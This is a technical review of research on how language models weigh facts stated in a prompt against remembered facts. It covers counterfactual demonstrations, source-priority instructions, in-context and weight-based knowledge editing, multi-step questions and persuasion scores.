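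This check can't rule out a third shortcut, in which the model looks for the name that seems out of place, like the Danube in a sentence about Cairo. It could learn to do this because the same program edits the passages in the demonstrations and in the test, and each edited passage contains such a name. On a true passage, where no name stands out, the model could answer from memory and still be right. To test for this shortcut, researchers would have to make the demonstrations and the test passages by different methods, for example by using swapped names in the demonstrations and newly written articles in the test.

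Whether the demonstrations resemble the test question in subject probably matters less. Random counterfactual demonstrations gave a ratio of 5.0% in Si's test and similar ones gave 7.0% with Zhou's base wording, although the models and question sets differed. Si and colleagues also ran a reading test without conflicts on six datasets, including biomedical and textbook questions. GPT-3's average F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, was 77.2 whether the eight demonstrations came from the same dataset as the test question or from other datasets. At least for ordinary reading, demonstrations seem to work mainly by making the task clear.

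### How much of the gain comes from a weak starting prompt

If demonstrations and wording mainly make the task clear, they should help most when the original prompt leaves it unclear. Zhou's base template leaves it unclear because it contains no instruction. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, found evidence for this prediction on 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1. For each of three datasets, they collected 12 prompts, half written by people and half by language models, and used a small set of held-out questions to choose one for each model.

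One dataset was CounterFact, whose passages are single sentences stating a simple claim, such as a false birthplace for Barack Obama. With a good prompt, almost every model nearly always gave the passage's answer. Pythia-6.9B rose from 56.5% to 99.6%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 53.1% to 97.2%. On edited passages from Natural Questions, Qwen improved only from 41.1% to 57.5%, and Pythia stayed at 43.9%. Both did slightly worse on conflicting evidence in DRUID, a fact-checking dataset of real claims and web evidence.

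Hagström and colleagues attribute part of this difference to their starting prompts. The CounterFact prompt was only the sentence to complete, as in earlier research. The prompts for the other two datasets already had instructions and solved examples, which left less room for improvement. They also chose each prompt for its average performance on helpful, conflicting and irrelevant passages, so a prompt chosen only for conflicts might have done better on Natural Questions. Even so, success on one-sentence facts is poor evidence that a prompt will work on longer passages.

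### Instructions on current models

Recent models have had far more training in following instructions, and they almost always answer from the prompt when the evidence is a short, simple statement. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed a false one-sentence claim before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, with no demonstrations or instruction. GPT-5.5 gave the claim's answer 98.4% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The questions were not limited to those the models could answer without the claim, which were only 40% to 62% of the total. But GPT-5.5 and Claude followed the claim about as often, 98.7% of the time, on the third of the questions with the most popular subjects.

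Jeripity Venkata then told the models which source to use on 100 questions. One prompt began "Based ONLY on the following document" and ruled out prior knowledge. The other warned that the document might contain errors and added, "Use your own knowledge, not the document." The paper reports that all five models followed the document 100% of the time with the first prompt, and from 6.1% (GPT-5.5) to 70.8% (DeepSeek V3) of the time with the second.

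These percentages leave out replies that matched neither answer, as the paper's own breakdown by popularity reveals. The table gives the rates as shares of all replies, calculated from that breakdown:

| Model | Follows the claim, no instruction | Follows the claim when told to use its own knowledge | Neither answer when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 5% | 18% |
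| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 5% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 6% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 63% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 41% | 19% |

With the document-only instruction, each model still followed the claim in at least 91% of all replies in every popularity group. The instruction helped Llama 4 Maverick most, since without it that model followed the claim only 72% of the time on the most popular subjects. The other models had little room to improve. Giving the passage together with the question from the start also helps. When the models had already answered from memory and the user then presented the same claim as a new source, Claude's rate of following it fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%.

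An instruction to use only the passage is much less effective when the passage is longer and hard to believe. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions and told them to answer strictly from the given text. Some passages matched the model's remembered answer, some contradicted it plausibly, and some contradicted it with claims that GPT-4o had rewritten to be implausible. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower on the implausible passages than on the matching ones. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 chose exactly the right answer 87.4% of the time with matching passages, 70.2% with plausible contradictions and 41.6% with implausible ones.

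Sun and colleagues tested whether a more forceful instruction helps by comparing "Try to answer based on", "Answer the question based only on" and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" on two small models. Averaged over tasks that called for the passage, memory or both, Mistral-7B's score rose from 45.7% with the weakest wording to 49.5% with the strongest, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2% to 30.8%. When Mistral-7B had to use only the passage and the passage plausibly contradicted its memory, it scored 53.9% with the strongest wording and about 58% with the others. The figures are hard to interpret because Mistral-7B did better in this experiment on contradicting passages than on agreeing ones, the reverse of the main results. They give no reason to expect more forceful wording to help.

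Changing the evidence worked better. When Sun and colleagues added an explanation of why the passage's answer was right, the Qwen model's score on plausible contradictions rose from 70.2% to 85.5% and Mistral-7B's from 28.5% to 42.2%, though OLMo2-7B's fell slightly. Repeating the original passage to the same length, without the explanation, worked about as well or better. Repetition requires no new writing, but when the models still made errors, they tended to give whichever answer appeared most often in the prompt.

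### Instructions that say which source wins

A prompt's writer can also include a rule about conflicts without thinking much about it. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this with questions about dated news events and news-style passages written by Gemini 3 Flash. Unlike Longpre's edits, most of the false passages were complete accounts written to support the wrong answer.

The baseline prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct if the two disagreed. On events from before the models' cutoffs, o4-mini then gave the false passage's answer 33.9% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 42.7% of the time. Another prompt, called Verify, told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then to answer from it or abstain. The rates rose to 87.0% and 74.8% with Verify, although it sounds more cautious. On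 questions that o4-mini had answered correctly without a passage, its rate rose by 60 percentage points.

The most likely reason is that Verify implicitly changes which source has priority. A false passage can pass the check if it is relevant, detailed and consistent with itself, and the model then answers from it. Lai and Huang tried to separate the effects of the priority instruction and the check, using 902 questions about events after the models' cutoffs. With a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check, all five models tested gave the passage's answer 96.7% to 97.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% to 95.1% with the baseline. Adding the check lowered the rate by less than 2 percentage points for o4-mini but by 17.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison doesn't exactly isolate the effect of each instruction.

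Asking the model to check a true passage can lower its accuracy. When the passage was true and the event was from before the cutoff, GPT-5.1 answered correctly 92.3% of the time with the baseline prompt and 62.5% with Verify. Nearly all of the lost correct answers became abstentions. A user who has already verified a passage should therefore give it priority and leave out the request to check it.

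Neither Lai and Huang nor Jeripity Venkata tested presenting the passage as Bob's opinion or using counterfactual demonstrations, so it is unclear whether either technique still adds anything on current models. A plain instruction already gives update rates above 95%, so any further gain on simple questions would have to be small.

### Facts that have really changed

The evidence that these gains carry over from edited passages to real changes is mostly indirect. Zhou and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions about news from 2022, with documents found by a web search. With every wording, text-davinci-003 correctly answered all 63 questions that the documents answered. The new templates therefore could not improve accuracy on those questions, but they made the model answer "I don't know" more often when the documents were irrelevant. Many of these questions probably involved no conflict,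 since a model has no remembered answer about an event it has never read about.

FutureBench's questions about events after the cutoff are a harder test because the model had to write the answer. When the passage was true, accuracy with the baseline prompt ranged from 71.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 86.9% for GPT-5.1, which is below the best results on counterfactual passages. However, the baseline prompt allowed the models to abstain or to answer from their own knowledge instead of the passage, so accuracy might be higher with an instruction to use the passage.

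Real changes are also likely to be harder than edited ones. In work that Augenstein describes, the best predictor that a passage would fail to change a model's answer was how changeable the fact is, ahead of how popular the subject is. Natural Questions contains many facts that will never change, such as who fought in the First World War. A prompt that works on those may do less well on governors and football coaches, which are the answers people most often need to update.

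Real reports of a change tend to mention the old answer. The sentence "Josh Shapiro succeeded Tom Wolf as governor" contains both names, whereas entity substitution is meant to remove every trace of the original. According to Sun and colleagues, a 2024 study of real documents by Kortukov and colleagues found that models updated their answers more reliably than synthetic tests had suggested, but were more likely to keep a wrong remembered answer if it appeared anywhere in the passage. Counterfactual demonstrations made by substitution don't show a model how to handle passages that contain the old answer.

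Demonstrations based on real changes could. Each would pair a passage that names both the old and the new answer with a question about the present, and give the new answer:

```
Passage: Rishi Sunak resigned as prime minister of the United
Kingdom on 5 July 2024. Keir Starmer took office the same day.
Question: Who was prime minister of the UK at the end of July 2024?
Answer: Keir Starmer
```

If a model's training ended before July 2024, its remembered answer to this example differs from the passage's, and the passage is right. That conflict seems to be what makes counterfactual demonstrations work. This example is also true, and the model has to work out which of the two names is current. For a model with a later cutoff, it would be an ordinary true demonstration, the kind that did not help GPT-3 on Natural Questions, so the examples would need replacing with each new model.

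## Applying an update to the questions it affects and to no others

In the conflict tests described so far, every question was about the altered fact in the passage, so a model could have scored perfectly by always copying its answer from the passage. In practice, a user may add an update to the prompt and then ask about something else. After an update that Josh Shapiro is governor of Pennsylvania, for example, the model shouldn't name him when asked who is governor of Ohio.

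A good update changes the answer to every question that depends on the new fact, including rewordings of the original question, and leaves all other answers alone. Researchers call the first requirement generalisation or generality, and the second specificity or locality. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both strictly, requiring answers to agree with the new fact even where they only follow from it logically, and output on unrelated questions to be identical to that of the unedited model.

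### Success rate and drawdown

Si and colleagues tested GPT-3 on somewhat weaker versions of these requirements. Their success rate is the share of reworded questions to which the model gives the new answer. Their drawdown is the accuracy lost on unrelated questions:

```
drawdown = accuracy on unrelated questions without the update
         − accuracy on the same questions with the update
```

For FEVER, the new answer was the opposite of GPT-3's original true-or-false verdict on a claim, and the update was a sentence supporting the new answer. For zsRE, the new answer came from a smaller question-answering model's predictions and differed from GPT-3's answer. The unrelated questions were a random sample from each dataset's training data.

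Every prompt had 16 demonstrations, in one of three mixes. The first contained only ordinary questions and answers. The second added questions paired with a relevant update and answered from it. The third also added questions paired with an irrelevant update, with their original answers unchanged.

| Demonstrations | FEVER success | FEVER drawdown | zsRE success | zsRE drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
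| Ordinary questions only | 44.2% | 0.2 points (85.1% to 84.9%) | 92.9% | 0.3 points (40.0% to 39.7%) |
| With relevant updates | 100.0% | 35.3 points (83.9% to 48.6%) | 99.9% | 28.1 points (39.7% to 11.6%) |
| With relevant and irrelevant updates | 99.9% | 0.5 points (84.0% to 83.5%) | 98.8% | 0.5 points (40.6% to 40.1%) |

With ordinary demonstrations, GPT-3's answers reflected most of the zsRE updates but fewer than half of the FEVER updates. This is likely because a zsRE update contains the new answer, which the model can copy, whereas FEVER requires the model to work out whether the update supports the claim.

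Adding relevant updates fixed this but made GPT-3 much less accurate on unrelated questions. Its accuracy on unrelated FEVER claims fell to about chance. The drop on zsRE was smaller in percentage points, but GPT-3 started at only 39.7% accuracy, so it lost about 70% of its correct answers. The third mix kept nearly all of the gain in success and cut the drop in accuracy on unrelated questions to half a percentage point on both datasets.

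That half-point drawdown is a net change in accuracy, so it doesn't count wrong answers that turn into different wrong answers. About 60% of GPT-3's answers to the unrelated zsRE questions were wrong before the update, so more than 0.5% of the answers may have changed. Comparing each answer with and without the update would show these changes.

### Why the demonstrations need an irrelevant update

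In the second mix, whenever a demonstration contained an update, the answer came from it. GPT-3 could learn from this to answer from any update it was given. A demonstration with an irrelevant update breaks the pattern, like the third one in this prompt:

```
Question: What is the chemical symbol for gold?
Answer: Au

Update: Kazakhstan changed the name of its capital from
Nur-Sultan back to Astana in September 2022.
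Question: Which city is the capital of Kazakhstan?
Answer: Astana

Update: Finland joined NATO in April 2023.
Question: Which ocean lies to the west of Portugal?
Answer: the Atlantic

Update: Josh Shapiro succeeded Tom Wolf as governor of
Pennsylvania in January 2023.
Question: Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?
Answer:
```

The third demonstration requires the model to check whether the update is relevant to the question. Without it, the answer "Josh Shapiro" would fit the pattern of the prompt.

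Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, turned this idea into a method called in-context knowledge editing (IKE). Its "copy" demonstrations repeat the new fact, its "update" demonstrations reword the question, and its "retain" demonstrations ask about something else and keep the original answer.

They tested it on CounterFact, where the unrelated questions are much harder than Si's random ones because they have the same relation and the same original answer as the edited fact. If an edit moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, for example, such a question might ask which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The scores below show how often GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gave the right answer a higher probability than the competing one:

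| Prompt | Reworded questions | Neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|
| New fact only, no demonstrations | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| IKE with 32 demonstrations | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| IKE without "copy" | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| IKE without "update" | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| IKE without "retain" | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| IKE with randomly chosen demonstrations | 95.8 | 45.0 |

Before any edit, GPT-J scored 83.2 on the neighbouring questions. Demonstrations without "retain" examples did more damage than no demonstrations, as in Si's second mix.

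Random demonstrations worked well enough for Si and colleagues, who tested them on random unrelated questions. They did not work well enough on these questions, which are closer to the update, and Zheng and colleagues got much better results by choosing the demonstrations most similar to the update. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a case where choosing by similarity failed, probably because some "retain" demonstrations were about languages while the update was about a location. Using only demonstrations about locations corrected the answer.

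IKE's specificity also varies between studies. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested IKE on zsRE with Llama-2-7B. IKE scored 0.996 on the edited questions and 0.992 on rewordings, but only 0.641 on unrelated questions.

### Editing the weights instead

Zheng and colleagues compared IKE with ROME, a method that finds the layer where a model seems to store a fact and changes that layer's weights to insert a new fact. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.6 on reworded questions and 78.5 on neighbouring ones, slightly better than IKE on both. In their introduction, they report that IKE improves specificity by 30 points over ROME, but this is a difference in the average probability gap between the right and the wrong answer, which was 35.2 points for IKE and 5.0 for ROME. The right answer was more probable than the wrong one about equally often with both methods.

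IKE also worked on a much larger model, the open 175-billion-parameter OPT. It scored 98.8 on reworded questions. On neighbouring questions it scored 85.1, compared with 86.9 for the unedited model.

A bigger difference appears when the questions ask about consequences of the new fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test set called RippleEdits around six kinds of question. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column shows the accuracy of text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, on edits to popular subjects when the prompt simply began with "Imagine that" and the new fact:

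| Test | What should hold after the edit | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe | 31.0% |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 86.1% |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 65.6% |
| Subject aliasing | The edit also applies under Prince's full name | 100% |
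| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 83.8% |

This one-line prompt beat ROME by 29 points on average with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and by more than 10 with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. These figures come from favourable cases, because Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions the model could answer beforehand.

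In a sample of 200 failures, LLaMA declined to answer 71% of the time with the prompt but 45% with ROME, which more often led to a wrong answer or unrelated text. GPT-3 also often declined on logical generalisation, its weakest test, doing so in 49 of 100 sampled replies. The word "imagine" may partly explain this, since it leaves open what else is different in the imagined world.

More recent results still favour the prompt for questions an update should affect, but not for questions it should leave unchanged. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, compared several methods on 100 RippleEdits edits. Retrieving the new fact into the prompt scored 39.6% with GPT-J and 43.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, while ROME scored 13.1% and 14.5%. On CounterFact's neighbouring questions, whose answers should not change, the same kind of prompt scored only 0.46 and 0.41,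 while WISE, which stores edits in an added memory module, scored at least 0.999 on both models. A new fact on its own in the prompt changes the answers to too many questions, as it did in Zheng's test without demonstrations.

### Questions that depend on several facts

A question such as "In which country was the director of *Jaws* born?" takes two steps, often called hops. The model has to identify the director, Steven Spielberg, and then his country of birth. If an update changes the first answer, the second has to change with it.

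Si and colleagues looked at the link between the steps using HotpotQA and a set of human-written sub-questions. GPT-3 had no passages to read. In the step-by-step prompts, the demonstrations contained written-out reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The figures are exact match:

| Prompt | Whole question | First sub-question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.0% | 40.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25.2% | 30.3% |
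| Step-by-step, with a human-written first sub-question | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| The same, with the correct answer to that sub-question | 44.3% | supplied |

When GPT-3 wrote its own reasoning, it got the first step right less often than when asked the sub-question directly, presumably because it often started with a poor sub-question, or at least a different one from the human's. Supplying the sub-question helped, and supplying its answer as well raised accuracy on the whole question by another 14 points, to 44.3%. GPT-3 scored about the same, 43.3%, when asked the second sub-question on its own. So once it was given the first answer, it answered the whole question about as well as its knowledge of the second fact allowed.

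So the later step did adapt to a fact in the prompt. But the supplied answers were true, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-3 would use a new fact in its later reasoning when it remembered a different one. People also split up each question and answered the first part, which removed much of the difficulty.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether changing a fact also changes the answers that depend on it. It takes chains of two to four facts that GPT-J could recall individually, changes at least one fact in each chain, and asks a question whose answer is at the end of the chain. For instance, if the British prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too.

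Models with edited weights answered few of the questions correctly. Before any edits, GPT-J answered 40.5% correctly. After editing with MEMIT, an extension of ROME for large numbers of facts, it recalled 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the questions correctly, or 11.8% with step-by-step reasoning. On facts that really changed between 2021 and 2023, ROME inserted every new fact, but the edited model answered only 0.3% of the questions correctly, or 11.3% with reasoning. These scores are generous because Zhong and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and counted it as correct if at least one reply was right.

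Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found an explanation for why models of about 8 billion parameters can state a fact but not use it. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. To name her country's head of state without writing out the steps, the model must represent the country in its middle layers, where the second step, finding the head of state, begins. But fine-tuning mainly changes what happens near the output, where the model produces the word "Japan", so the middle layers still represent her old country.

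Shi checked this by inserting the model's own internal representation of the new country at that point. On one form of the questions, this raised the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models from 21–28% to about 55%. Training the model to produce the right representation worked better. The trained model correctly answered 71% of 213 two-step questions, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning and 54% for the unedited model on the original facts. Changing a model's weights therefore does not have to cause this failure.

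Other methods train the weights to reproduce the model's behavior when the new fact is in its prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) largely matched the results of prompting on CounterFact this way, and *In-Context Editing* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea by aligning the model's outputs with and without the added context. In Shi's comparison, a method of this type that also trained on multi-step questions scored only 34% to 38% on the two-step questions, a little above ordinary fine-tuning.

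*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that putting a new fact in the prompt and editing the model's weights both usually succeeded on the edited fact but did much worse on multi-step questions. The gap was larger in smaller models.

A model may also reach the right final answer through a wrong intermediate step, so *PokeMQA* (2023) counts an answer as correct only if every intermediate answer is correct too.

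### Choosing among thousands of stored updates

A prompt can hold only so many updates, and most would be irrelevant to any one question. The usual solution is to keep the updates in an external store and add only the relevant ones to the prompt. Deleting an entry from the store then removes that update. Repeated weight edits can be much less predictable. In Singh's tests, after 25 edits in a row, accuracy on both earlier edits and unrelated questions had collapsed with ROME, but not with MEMIT.

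Multi-step questions make the search harder, because the question may not mention the fact that has changed. Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, gets around this by splitting the question up and searching at each step. One of their test questions asks where the employer of the creator of *WALL-E* has its headquarters. Two invented updates apply: James Watt created *WALL-E*, and the University of Glasgow has its headquarters in Beijing. MeLLo should proceed like this:

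1. The model writes the first sub-question, "Who created *WALL-E*?", and answers it from memory with Andrew Stanton.
2. A retriever finds the stored update closest in meaning to the sub-question. It contradicts the answer, so the model changes it to James Watt.
3. The model asks who employed James Watt and answers the University of Glasgow. The closest stored update does not contradict this, so the answer stands.
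4. The model asks where the university has its headquarters and answers Glasgow. The second update contradicts this, and the final answer is Beijing.

The third step matters as much as the others, because no update applies to it. Singh first built a similar system on the assumption that every step would have a stored update. It got 5.0% of a sample of *MQuAKE* questions right, compared with 22.5% when the model was asked each whole question at once. When he let the model answer from memory wherever no update matched, the score rose to 47.5%.

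MeLLo did much better than weight editing, but its accuracy fell as the store grew. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly when the system held the updates for one question or for the whole test set:

| Method | Invented changes, 1 question | Invented changes, 3,000 questions | Real changes, 1 question | Real changes, 1,868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT on GPT-J | 11.8% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
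| MeLLo on GPT-J | 38.9% | 14.2% | 85.9% | 30.7% |
| MeLLo on GPT-3.5 | 52.1% | 30.9% | 91.1% | 85.5% |

A larger store contains more updates that resemble the right one. Questions about the invented changes are probably harder because each can depend on up to four changes, all of which the retriever has to find, while a question about real changes depends on only one. The stronger model also performed far better with the full store of real changes, probably because it was better at rejecting retrieved updates that did not apply.

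*K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) used a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, to work out some consequences of an edit beforehand and generate extra edits for those related facts. This reduced the need for reasoning and improved answers to multi-step questions. K-Edit changed the model's weights, but a store of updates could hold the same consequences as sentences.

MeLLo relies on the language model to decide whether an update applies. SERAC, an earlier system, uses a separate component called a scope classifier. If the classifier finds that a stored edit covers the question, SERAC passes the question to a second model, which *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes as trained specifically for updated knowledge. Otherwise, the original model answers.

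The simplest rule is to apply the closest update if its match score exceeds a threshold. In one of Singh's tests, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed nothing, because the wrong matches scored above 0.97. The best match's lead over the second-best can be more informative. When Singh required a lead of 0.15 in a test with 400 stored edits, the score for leaving other answers alone rose from 0.57 to 1.0.

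Standard tests give little credit for correctly deciding whether to use an update. Singh took 1,689 questions from three datasets and tried three options on each: reciting the stored update, reasoning from retrieved evidence, or ignoring the updates and answering from memory. Every question was about something that had changed, so ignoring the updates was never the only option that worked, and a perfect scope classifier would have scored no better than a fixed rule that always used an update.

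When Singh deleted the matching update for half of the questions, ignoring the store became the only way to answer 52 of them correctly, and a perfect classifier scored 4.2 points higher than the fixed rule. Deleting entries is only a rough substitute for using real unrelated questions. The hardest unrelated questions are about the same subject as an update, such as when Josh Shapiro was born, because a search for his name is likely to return the news that he became governor.

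## What decides whether a passage outweighs memory

A model can receive an update that answers the question and still give its remembered answer. Much of how often this happens depends on the demonstrations and instructions in the prompt. The same GPT-3 model retained 4.5% of its remembered answers with one set of demonstrations and 60.8% with another. The rest depends on the passage, how well the model has learned the fact, the model's size and training, and what the model has already written.

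### Fluent passages and word-swapped passages

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues suspected that Longpre's method made models look harder to update than they are, because swapping one name in a passage leaves other clues to the old answer. In one of their examples, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. when given the edited sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument."

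They therefore had a language model write the contradicting passages from scratch. For each of eight models, they did the following:

1. Ask the question without a passage, and have the model give an answer and an explanation. For "Who is the chief scientist of Google DeepMind?", it might name Demis Hassabis and describe his career there.
2. Choose another answer of the same type, such as Jeff Dean, and have ChatGPT write a passage that supports it.
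3. Check with a separate program that each text supports its answer. The researchers inspected 200 of this program's decisions by hand and found 99% of them correct.
4. Give the model its own explanation as evidence and ask again. If the answer changes, drop the question, because the model did not hold its remembered answer firmly.

Most of the questions came from PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions built from Wikidata facts. At the fourth step, between 2.3% and 16.6% of the PopQA answers changed, depending on the model. Unlike Si and colleagues, Xie and colleagues also kept questions that a model had answered wrongly, because a model can remember a wrong answer. In the conflict test, the model chose between the remembered answer, the passage's answer and "Uncertain".

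When the passage was a word-swapped version of the model's own explanation, the models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, often kept their remembered answers despite instructions to use the passage. With the newly written passages, all eight models mostly gave the passage's answer. With two passages supporting the new answer and none supporting the old one, the memorisation ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4, and no model exceeded 15.8%. The researchers read 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer despite a fluent passage. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous or contradicted common sense, or the question strongly suggested an answer.

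Jeripity Venkata sums up the contrast by saying that models retained 47% of their answers in Longpre's tests and updated 96% in Xie's. Longpre and colleagues do not report the 47% figure, only maximum rates of 20% and 75% for reader models trained on different question sets. The 96% probably comes from ChatGPT's ratio of 3.7%, which covers only one of the eight models, tested with two passages in its prompt.

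Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence, but their fluent passages also include more support for the false answer than the word-swapped ones do. One passage backs the claim that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France by citing a government website and placing the royal palace in Néma. Another credits a Vivaldi opera to a composer of video-game music and invents a premiere at La Scala in 2019.

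*Memory vs. Context?* helps to separate these influences. Its basic test contradicts the model's memory with a single sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", which contains no clue to Warsaw except the country's name. Replacing that sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens still made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. Fluent passages must therefore do more than remove clues to the remembered answer.

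Repetition may explain the gain better than length alone. Putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in some Ministral-3 models. Stating the false sentence twice raised the rate to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. A fluent passage usually states its answer more than once, and Sun and colleagues also found that repeating a passage helped about as much as adding an explanation.

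Coherence is not essential either. GPT-3 reached its update rate of about 85% on word-swapped passages, with demonstrations that Xie's prompts lacked.

A passage needs more support when the prompt also contains a case for the old answer. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT its own explanation of its remembered answer along with a contradicting passage, and it chose the passage's answer 56.7% of the time. When they cut the passage down to its bare answer, this fell to 18.8%. Cutting the explanation down to the remembered answer made almost no difference: ChatGPT chose that answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 42.7% before. With no competing text in the prompt, a bare claim is usually enough to outweigh a current model's memory.

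### Claims that are hard to believe

A fluent passage can still make an absurd claim. Longpre and colleagues produced absurd claims by swapping in the wrong type of entity. In one passage, the United Nations, instead of Saint Peter, guards the gates of heaven. Human raters found only 16% of the passages with these swaps fluent.

How often the T5 reader accepted a replacement answer depended on the type of the original answer. When a name replaced a date or number in a question from the training set, the memorisation ratio was at least 83%. The reader accepted the replacement more often when the original answer was a person, place or organisation. On new questions whose answers did not appear in the training set, the ratio was low for every combination, presumably because the reader had little to remember. In a sample of 40 replies to absurd replacements that matched neither answer, 26 contained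 something that was not in the passage, compared with 19 for ordinary swaps.

GPT-5.2's loss of about 31 points on implausible passages shows that implausibility still matters for current models. While inspecting 60 false one-sentence claims that Llama 4 Maverick had resisted, Jeripity Venkata found by accident that a few were impossible. In one, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American senator Rand Paul. In another, John Farrow, a film director who died in 1963, directed *Breaking Bad*, a television series that began in 2008.

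However, most of the 60 claims contradicted correct answers that Llama had given without them. Plausibility is hard to separate from memory, because a model can identify a claim as impossible only if it has stored something about the people or things involved.

### Well-known facts and well-known names

Popular subjects appear more often in training data, so a model's memory of them should be harder to override. Xie and colleagues found this pattern when the prompt contained both the model's explanation and a contradicting passage. The memorisation ratio rose with Wikipedia page views of the question's subject, reaching 80% for GPT-4 on questions about the most popular subjects.

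*Memory vs. Context?* found the pattern in only some models. It compared how often a country's name appears in ordinary text with how often each model kept the country's real capital as its answer. The two clearly rose together in 17 of the 31 models but were unrelated in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia, and this data may have included even the rarest capitals often enough for the models to memorize them firmly. Word counts from ordinary text may also be a poor guide to what is in Qwen3's training data.

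Whether a subject's popularity matters seems to depend on the prompt. When Jeripity Venkata gave models only a false sentence and a question, popularity made a large difference only for Llama 4 Maverick, which followed the sentence 94.7% of the time for the most obscure third of subjects and 72.0% for the most popular. When the prompt instead told the models to use their own knowledge, popularity mattered for the others too. DeepSeek V3, for example, followed the false sentence 76.5% of the time for obscure subjects and 39.4% for popular ones.

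The popularity of the new answer can also matter. Longpre and colleagues took questions whose answer is a person, sorted the people in Wikidata into five groups by page views, and substituted a name from each group. The T5 reader gave the passage's answer more often when the name was well known. With obscure names, it more often gave the original answer or a third one. The effect was clear only when the question or its answer appeared in the training set. If the effect carries over to real updates, a passage naming an obscure new office-holder would override memory less often than one naming a famous one.

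Augenstein describes work which found that models are harder to update on changeable facts than on popular ones. Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect, measuring change by the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry. The edit counts were uncorrelated with popularity (−0.002), and only popularity predicted whether a model would follow the false claim. This is weak evidence against the earlier result, because most of the questions were about things that do not change, such as who directed a film, and the counts included every edit to an entry. An edit to Rand Paul's voting record, for instance, would be counted even though it has no bearing on who his father is.

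### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Page views are only an indirect measure of how strong a model's memory is. Du and colleagues instead use the model's own probabilities to measure a passage's effect. In one of their examples, a prompt states that Harry hugged Voldemort and then asks how friendly the two are. The model can draw on years of *Harry Potter* text to answer, but it has only the prompt if the names are Susie and Alia.

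Their persuasion score belongs to a context, meaning any text placed before the question. It measures how far that context moves the model's probabilities for the possible answers:

```
persuasion(context, question)
  = sum over answers a of  p(a | context, question)
                           × ln [ p(a | context, question) / p(a | question) ]
```

Here p(a | question) is the model's probability for the answer, averaged over all the contexts in the test. A question's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score of those contexts. It equals the drop in uncertainty given by the earlier entropy formula for susceptibility.

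Suppose a model asked for the capital of Slovenia can answer only Ljubljana or Oz, and there are four equally likely contexts. One is the sentence "The capital of Slovenia is Oz", after which the model gives Oz a probability of 70%. The other three are about something else, and after each of them the probability of Oz is 10%. The average probability of Oz across the four contexts is 25%.

```
persuasion of the Oz sentence  = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.25) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.75) ≈ 0.45
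persuasion of each other text  = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.75) ≈ 0.07
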